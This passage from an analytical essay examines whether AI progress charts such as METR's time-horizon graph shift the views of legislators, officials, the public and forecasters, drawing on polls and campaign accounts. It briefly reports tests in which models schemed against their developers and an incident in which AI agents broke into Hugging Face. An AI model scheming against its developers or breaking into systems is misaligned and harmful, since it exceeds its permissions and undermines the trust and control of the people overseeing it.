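when one might expect a programme that does twice as much good to be worth about twice as much.

Two simple aids made policymakers' valuations more sensitive to impact. One showed two programmes side by side instead of one at a time. The other, described in Toma and Bell's trial registration, converted a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. Together they raised the elasticity to 0.53, meaning that doubling a programme's impact would raise the value policymakers gave it by about 44%. Members of the public started lower, at 0.21, and their elasticity rose by a similar amount. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the side-by-side display helped them somewhat more than the cost calculation.

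The officials seem to have trouble judging a single large number without a comparison. A headline saying that AI can complete a week-long task doesn't give them one. METR's graph is better because it shows the newest model next to its predecessors. It could also show the growth over a longer period. An official might react more strongly to "34 times as long in two years" than to "doubling every 4.7 months", although the growth rate is the same.

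However, there is no agreement on how much an official's concern about AI should rise when task length doubles. Presentation aids could make officials more sensitive to the trend without making their response more appropriate.

### Local American officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can show whether officials' views about AI changed, but not why. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials in counties, cities and townships the same questions in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and again a year later (504 respondents). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

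| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Want government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who want this | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who want this | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about six times its standard error, so sampling error can't explain it. It's unclear how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT, because GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and popular image generators also came out between the surveys. Public concern about AI and the number of AI bills in state legislatures grew too. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. They had no comparison group of officials who weren't exposed to these developments, and such a group would have been hard to find.

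METR's time-horizon graph can't have contributed, because METR published it almost two years after the second survey. Officials' views can therefore change a great deal without it. This would also make the graph's effect hard to detect in later polls, since each point on it represents a new model that officials may have used or read about.

Officials, like the public, could agree about AI's effects and still want different policies. Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more willing to support policies to deal with them. Among all officials, 76% favoured retraining workers and 24% favoured a universal basic income.

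Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. This suggests their opinions were less fixed than those of the Danish councillors on private schools. But 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study a graph. These figures predate the models, incidents and campaigns of 2025 and 2026, and they describe local officials, not members of Congress.

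### What persuaded British parliamentarians?

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is the most detailed account of trying to change legislators' minds about AI. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the campaign group ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, describes meetings held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. At the end, she asked parliamentarians to support a public statement. The statement cites warnings from scientists and AI companies about human extinction, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. About one in three agreed.

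By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff, and the statement had over 100 supporters. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she also describes how the campaign spread.

She doesn't mention a trend chart in either post. In the earlier one, she recommends starting with the 2023 warning about extinction and showing parliamentarians the list of signatories. They sometimes remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She also used opinion polls and brought newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep. To explain how AI might escape human control, she described tests in which models had schemed against their developers.

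In the later post, she puts more weight on the influence of other parliamentarians. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, but after 40 or 50, members began introducing her to colleagues and found it easier to sign because people they trusted already had. Emails from constituents and visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes also helped win support.

She comes closest to describing a trend when she observes that the pace of AI development had become visible in everyday life, such as when she first saw a self-driving car on her street. She also jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more of what is coming than any polished pitch.

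Her account suggests why a campaigner might leave a graph out. She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks. They also needed an argument they could repeat to constituents. As in the Lords debates, a Nobel laureate's warning is easier to repeat than a 50% time horizon. She also warns that a pitch full of technical detail is quickly forgotten.

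On the other hand, one staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" METR's graph could correct that kind of belief, but a list of famous names wouldn't. She doesn't report that she tried a graph and it failed, so her success without one is weak evidence that graphs don't work.

Her record is also weak evidence that the briefings changed beliefs. Everyone in it had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. She had no control group and didn't measure what people believed beforehand. MPs could also sign the statement without becoming more worried about extinction, for example because friends had signed it or, for Labour MPs, because it repeated a promise in their party's manifesto.

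Expert warnings appear to work very well for ControlAI, but they did worst of the eleven arguments in AI Impacts' survey of the public. This may be because AI Impacts measured whether people raised their estimate of the risk, while ControlAI counts politicians' public support. A Nobel laureate's name might not change a politician's estimate, but it makes an unusual position easier to defend in public.

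Predictions about what legislators will accept can also be badly wrong. Staffers and MPs who saw a draft of the statement told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but some legislators did. Campaigners' assumptions about whether graphs persuade people could also be wrong.

ControlAI could test this fairly easily, since García Martínez already recommends using about a fifth of a pitch to try out new material. She could show METR's graph at a random half of her next 140 briefings. If about half of parliamentarians normally sign, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of around 24 percentage points in that share. Asking everyone afterwards to forecast the length of tasks AI will be able to complete would be more informative, because it could detect learning even in people who never signed.

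### How unusual is the campaign's success?

The fullest assessment of ControlAI's outreach is not very independent. lgonza and a co-author, who wrote it, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They also gave ControlAI a chance to comment on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

The count of supporters had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, after 16 months of work by about three full-time staff. Of the politicians who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters, 48.5% signed. If that share was one in three in May 2025, roughly six in ten of the politicians briefed since then must have signed, unless some of those briefed earlier signed later. The rise would fit García Martínez's account of colleagues influencing each other, though she had also had a year to improve her pitch.

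Many supporters seem to have signed without being persuaded in a briefing. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and at a signing rate of 48.5%, these account for about 78 of the 125 supporters. The other 47 or so signed by email, before a meeting began or in some other way. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited at or near the fastest rate. The comparison depends on what one counts. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or 13% of the House of Commons. ControlAI's 125 supporters include members of the Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and only about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

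The People's Pledge had big advantages, including a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and an issue that few members knew about. Its recruitment results are impressive, but comparing recruitment rates can't show how many people changed their minds.

ControlAI was also competing with a much larger lobbying effort by the AI industry. Several parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez that tech firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, though the industry concentrated on ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the government department responsible for AI recorded 314 ministerial meetings about it, with almost nine industry participants for every participant from outside industry. If ministers saw METR's graph in those meetings, many probably saw it alongside a case for investment.

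Some of the campaign's supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. If García Martínez's posts are a fair guide to the briefings, ControlAI won this support without showing trend charts.

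## Have beliefs moved as AI advanced, and did the charts cause it?

Pollsters have asked large samples of Americans the same questions about AI for several years. Since 2024, more Americans have come to expect AI to lead to job losses, more want regulation, and in the autumn of 2026 far more began to call AI a political priority. Their overall level of concern has barely changed. The timing of these shifts matches job news, incidents and an election campaign more closely than the release of AI trend charts.

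### Questions that kept their wording

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. METR first published its graph in March 2025, so the graph could not have caused that rise, which is the largest change in the series.

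Concern has been almost flat since then. It was 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026, a difference smaller than the latest survey's margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Between those two surveys, the longest 50% time horizon on METR's chart grew roughly fiftyfold, from about 18 minutes to around 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

The average stayed flat, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. From 2024 to 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. If AI's growing ability caused these shifts, it had opposite effects on the two groups.

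In a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). AI kept improving throughout, so its progress can't by itself explain why opinion changed direction.

Two other series cover the most recent period. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated many of its April 2025 questions in March 2026. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, compares October 2026 with the previous December.

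| Answer | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | McClain and Park | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
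| I want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI is one of my top five priorities for government | Navigator Research | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) |

Part of the 11-point rise in people expecting more harm than good came from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose eight points, from 54% to 62%.

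The increases in support for regulation are smaller and less certain. Each Quinnipiac poll has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the margin on the difference between two polls is about 4.7 points. The five-point rise only just exceeds that. Support for regulation was also high before most people could have seen an AI trend chart, which leaves less room for a chart to raise it.

A third series on regulation is easy to overread. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Americans increasingly doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, citing Fox News polls in which confidence fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a three-point difference would arise by chance fairly often.

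### How fast is too fast?

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too quickly. Fox News asked in January (RealClearPolling), and Pew Research Center asked in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov and The Economist asked around the start of June (YouGov, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked in late September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

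| Poll | Date in 2026 | "Too fast", everyone | "Too fast", people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 60% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 74% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 65% |

In the third column, opinion looks nearly constant from February to September, even though Anthropic's Mythos model, several chart updates and a serious break-in by AI agents came in that period. But more than 10% of people in the Pew and YouGov polls were unsure, compared with hardly anyone in the other two. The last column leaves out the unsure people, and its results depend more on the format of the question than on the date. Most of the unsure people would apparently choose "about right" if they had to pick an answer.

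Even the same pollster can get different answers within a short time. TechRadar reported 71% from another Economist/YouGov poll that spring, six points above the figure in the table. If a new chart shifted opinion by three or four points, comparing polls from different organisations could not reveal it.

"Too fast" is also a value judgment rather than an estimate of speed. Someone could conclude from METR's graph that AI is advancing twice as fast as she thought, and welcome the change.

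### Surprised by progress, but not expecting more

The March 2026 edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to measuring expectations. Of the 1,397 adults surveyed, 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast.

If people remember their expectations correctly, about half the country had underestimated AI and had reason to revise its forecasts. But many people probably never had a forecast, and "faster than I expected" is also a natural way to express unease. Women were 11 points more likely than men to choose that answer, and also 11 points more likely to tell Navigator they were more anxious than hopeful, which is a small sign that the answer partly reflects unease. On the Quinnipiac question, people with and without degrees differed by only three points. Quinnipiac had no earlier results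 for the question, so nobody can tell whether surprise was growing.

Gallup has a better measure of what people think AI can do. In 2023 and 2026 it asked whether AI performs various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Nearly all of that shift was to "about as well". The share answering "better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

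These changes are small for three years in which AI improved enormously, but beliefs did move in the direction of the evidence. The questions were also about everyday services, while METR's graph covers technical work that most people never see, so someone could have learned a lot from the graph without changing any of these answers.

People disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what it can do now. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic compared its own staff with American adults, both surveyed in August. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

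In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the public's forecasts of METR's measure followed the same pattern. In both surveys, people seem to know roughly where AI is now but to expect much slower growth from here. If that expectation is wrong, a trend chart is well suited to correcting it. However, Anthropic's staff are a poor standard for judging the public. They work with models that outsiders can't use, and people who expect AI to achieve great things are more likely to take a job there. Staff also have money and careers that depend on AI's success.

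### Chart releases and focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that draws public and political attention to a problem. AI had at least two such events in 2026. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention to AI risk.

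| Date | Chart release | Other event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR publishes its graph | |
| December 2025 | AISI publishes its *Frontier AI Trends Report* | |
| January 2026 | METR revises its tasks and finds faster growth | |
| 20 February 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| May 2026 | METR adds Mythos Preview, and AISI shortens its doubling time for cyber tasks | |
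| July 2026 | | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | | Coxon resigns |
| 20 November 2026 | METR publishes longer tasks | |

Only Navigator's question about priorities has enough readings to compare with these dates. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. Between December and August, METR and AISI published four important updates, and the share rose by half a point a month. Over the next two months it rose by five points a month, although neither organization published a comparable update. METR's next big release came in November.

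This is fairly good evidence that new charts didn't cause AI's rise on the public's list of priorities. It is weaker evidence that the Hugging Face break-in did. The August poll came after the break-in, and AI was still a priority for only 11%. People may have needed time to hear about the break-in, or later news may have mattered more. That news included Coxon's resignation, a private Senate briefing and a hearing on rogue AI, all in September, in the last weeks before the midterm elections. Monthly polls can't separate the effects of the break-in, the later news and the election.

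The same weeks had little visible effect on opinions of AI. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. People were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), even after a break-in by AI agents had been in the news for two months. Quinnipiac didn't report an earlier figure for that comparison, so the break-in might have narrowed the gap.

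The events of the autumn therefore seem to have made people treat an existing worry as more urgent, although inflation, at 61%, was still almost three times as common a priority as AI. Quinnipiac had found in March that 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. A campaigner who wanted Congress to act would have gained less by raising that number than by moving AI up from the bottom of voters' lists of priorities. A chart showing worried people how quickly AI was improving might help with that, but Navigator's figures give no evidence that one did.

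Legislators also responded to the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act and a bipartisan Senate bill both followed it. Representative Ted Lieu's case for a kill switch relied on recent incidents, and METR's own president discussed the break-in when he testified to the Senate. But two bills are too few to establish a pattern. Bills can take months to draft, and a sponsor with a finished draft has good reason to wait until colleagues are paying attention. An incident could therefore explain when a bill was introduced even if its sponsor was convinced much earlier, perhaps partly by a chart.

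Researchers could test the timing by counting AI bills in the 60 days before and after each date in the table. They would need a large increase to be confident, because chance alone would often move the count by four or five if members normally introduced 20 AI bills in 60 days. Researchers would also have to allow for recesses and elections, when members introduce fewer bills for reasons unrelated to AI.

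### Use, jobs and campaigning

Many more Americans have tried AI since METR published its graph. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Daily use rose from 14% to 21%, and daily use at work from 15% to 23%. People who watch a chatbot get better at tasks they do at work can learn about AI's progress without seeing a graph.

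It is less clear that using AI makes people worry. Among frequent users in Navigator's survey, 40% were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who rarely or never used it, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. If using AI made people hopeful, the rise in use should have reduced anxiety. But anxious people may avoid AI, in which case we can't infer the effect of using it from this comparison. Frequent users wanted more regulation almost as often as everyone else (62% compared with 66%), so being hopeful about AI evidently doesn't stop people from wanting it regulated.

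Job news is a stronger candidate, because answers to questions about jobs changed a lot, and young people's changed most. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. In Gallup's survey, the share for that age group rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Young workers had reason to worry. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark also found early-career declines but couldn't link them to companies' use of AI, so AI may not be the cause, though graduates who can't find a job may still blame it.

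METR's graph could explain this pattern only if it reached or persuaded mainly young people, an assumption the jobs explanation doesn't require. It could have done so, since it circulates mostly online, but nobody seems to have measured who sees it.

The midterm campaign gave people other reasons to think about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes company leaders calling for a slowdown, President Trump arguing against one because of China, and candidates fighting over data centres. Data centres raise worries that have little to do with AI's capabilities. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% chose higher electricity bills as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses.

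The campaign may also have begun to divide the parties. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 22. Some of this could come from differences between the pollsters, but the unsure option can't explain all of it, because only 6% of Republicans in YouGov's poll gave an answer other than "too quickly" or "about right". If the division is real, charts about AI are losing one of their advantages over charts about climate change.

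### Forecasters who already know the data

An effect should be easiest to find among expert forecasters, because most of them have seen METR's graph and they make numerical predictions. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how important AI would be to society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The institute asked again nine months later and compared the answers of people who took part both times.

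| Group | Average in mid-2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Members of the public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their answers most and ended close to the experts. The level superforecasters most often considered likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. The public's answers hardly changed. People who follow the evidence closely changed their minds more than people who don't, as one would expect if the evidence mattered. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one point, and 11% fell by more than one point.

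The institute's summary doesn't give reasons for the shift. Two people could have given the same higher number in 2026 because one had watched time horizons double and the other had watched investment grow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey in which forecasters agreed on the direction of AI's effects but not on why. Some thought high valuations and data-centre construction came from a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff.

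Knowing the trend also doesn't settle when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Each date was about 20 years after that group's date for eight-hour software tasks, and METR's graph provides little help in estimating that gap.

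*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. One of its authors has explained that the team had formed its views on timelines, and mostly finished writing, before METR published its graph, so the graph played no causal role. Because the forecast behind the scenario discusses whether time horizons will grow exponentially or faster still, anyone counting citations would have wrongly concluded that the graph had persuaded the team.

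The same author planned to see how the trend looked after the summer of 2025, and to expect advanced AI sooner if growth was already speeding up. This is more useful than most statements about charts because the author specified in advance which result would change their mind.

### What result would change your mind?

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this kind of statement in a small 2025 pilot, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The participants were 8 people experienced in AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast by 2029, then estimated it again assuming AI had achieved various test results.

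The researchers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The researchers would count progress as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

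At first the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concluded that AI performance at that level would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. However, nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, and the groups were so small that one or two different answers could have changed either median noticeably.

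A second hypothetical result was a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Both groups considered this result uninformative because many participants already expected AI to achieve it by 2027.

They were right to react weakly to a result they expected. Let *A* be the acceleration and *E* the test result. A consistent forecaster's beliefs must satisfy

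$$P(A \mid E) \le \frac{P(A)}{P(E)}$$

because the chance that both happen can't be greater than the chance of *A* alone. Someone who gives acceleration a 20% chance and considers the test result 80% likely can't go above 25% when the result arrives. To go from 8% to 18%, as the superforecasters' medians did, a forecaster must have thought the result less than 45% likely.

This limits how much a new point on a trend chart can change the beliefs of people who already trust the trend. Someone who trusts METR's line expects the next model to land near it, so they learn almost nothing when it does. The graph may have changed that person's mind in the spring of 2025 and only confirmed their view since. A study that looked only at reactions to new points would find no effect and miss the earlier change. Points far from the line should change such people's minds, as METR's estimate for Claude Opus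 4.6 changed Cotra's.

The pilot also found a disagreement that evidence about AI's abilities didn't resolve. The researchers asked about four extreme events, such as a COVID-level disaster or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' were above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but they remained far apart.

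Karger and colleagues found something similar in a much larger survey about the economy. On average, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts disagreed about growth and employment mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Even if METR's graph persuaded all of them to accept the same pace of progress, most of that disagreement would remain. Much of the disagreement about policy would remain too, since only 14% of economists supported a job guarantee, which the public favoured.

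These forecasters were predicting their own reactions, and people may respond differently to a real result. METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so the researchers have a good reason to question the same 18 people again. If their new estimates differ a lot from what their earlier answers implied, then stated reactions to hypothetical charts are a poor guide to how people react to real ones.

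### Before and after a release

To isolate a chart's effect outside an experiment, researchers would survey the same people shortly before and after it is published. Each METR result follows a new model's release by a week or more, so three surveys would work better than two. The first would come before the model's release, the second between the release and METR's result, and the third a few days after the result. A change in beliefs between the second and third surveys would be easier to attribute to the graph, especially if beliefs did not change over a similar period without a METR result.

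Revisions offer an even better test of whether charts change beliefs, because they alter the chart without any change in the AI. METR's January 2026 revision shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, so a forecaster who extended the line for two years would have predicted a task length about 2.2 times as long as before. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus keep dated records of predictions, so researchers could check at little cost whether forecasts about AI rose within days of that announcement.

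The Forecasting Research Institute may have collected similar evidence by accident. METR added Mythos Preview to its graph three days before the institute's spring survey closed, so the institute could compare people who answered before the update with those who answered after it. Late respondents probably differ from early ones in other ways, so the institute should also check whether the late group already differed in earlier surveys.

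With the general public, a before-and-after study would almost certainly fail, because too few people see any one chart. Suppose 5% of Americans saw METR's graph in a given week, and it made them five percentage points more likely to want regulation. National support would rise by a quarter of a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that with two separate samples, a pollster would need

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 2.8^2}{0.0025^2} \approx 627{,}000$$

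people in each. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, far more than most pollsters do, and plans to repeat the survey as AI advances. Two surveys of that size could detect a national change of about 0.9 points. If only 5% of people had seen the chart, it would have to move them by 17 points to produce such a change.

National polls can therefore look the same whether METR's graph has no effect or a moderate effect on the few people who see it. Forecasters, legislative staff and officials who work on AI are much better subjects, because most of them will see the graph within days. METR could make the comparison even cleaner by sending its next result to a random half of a forecasting panel two days before publication and asking the whole panel for new forecasts the next day.
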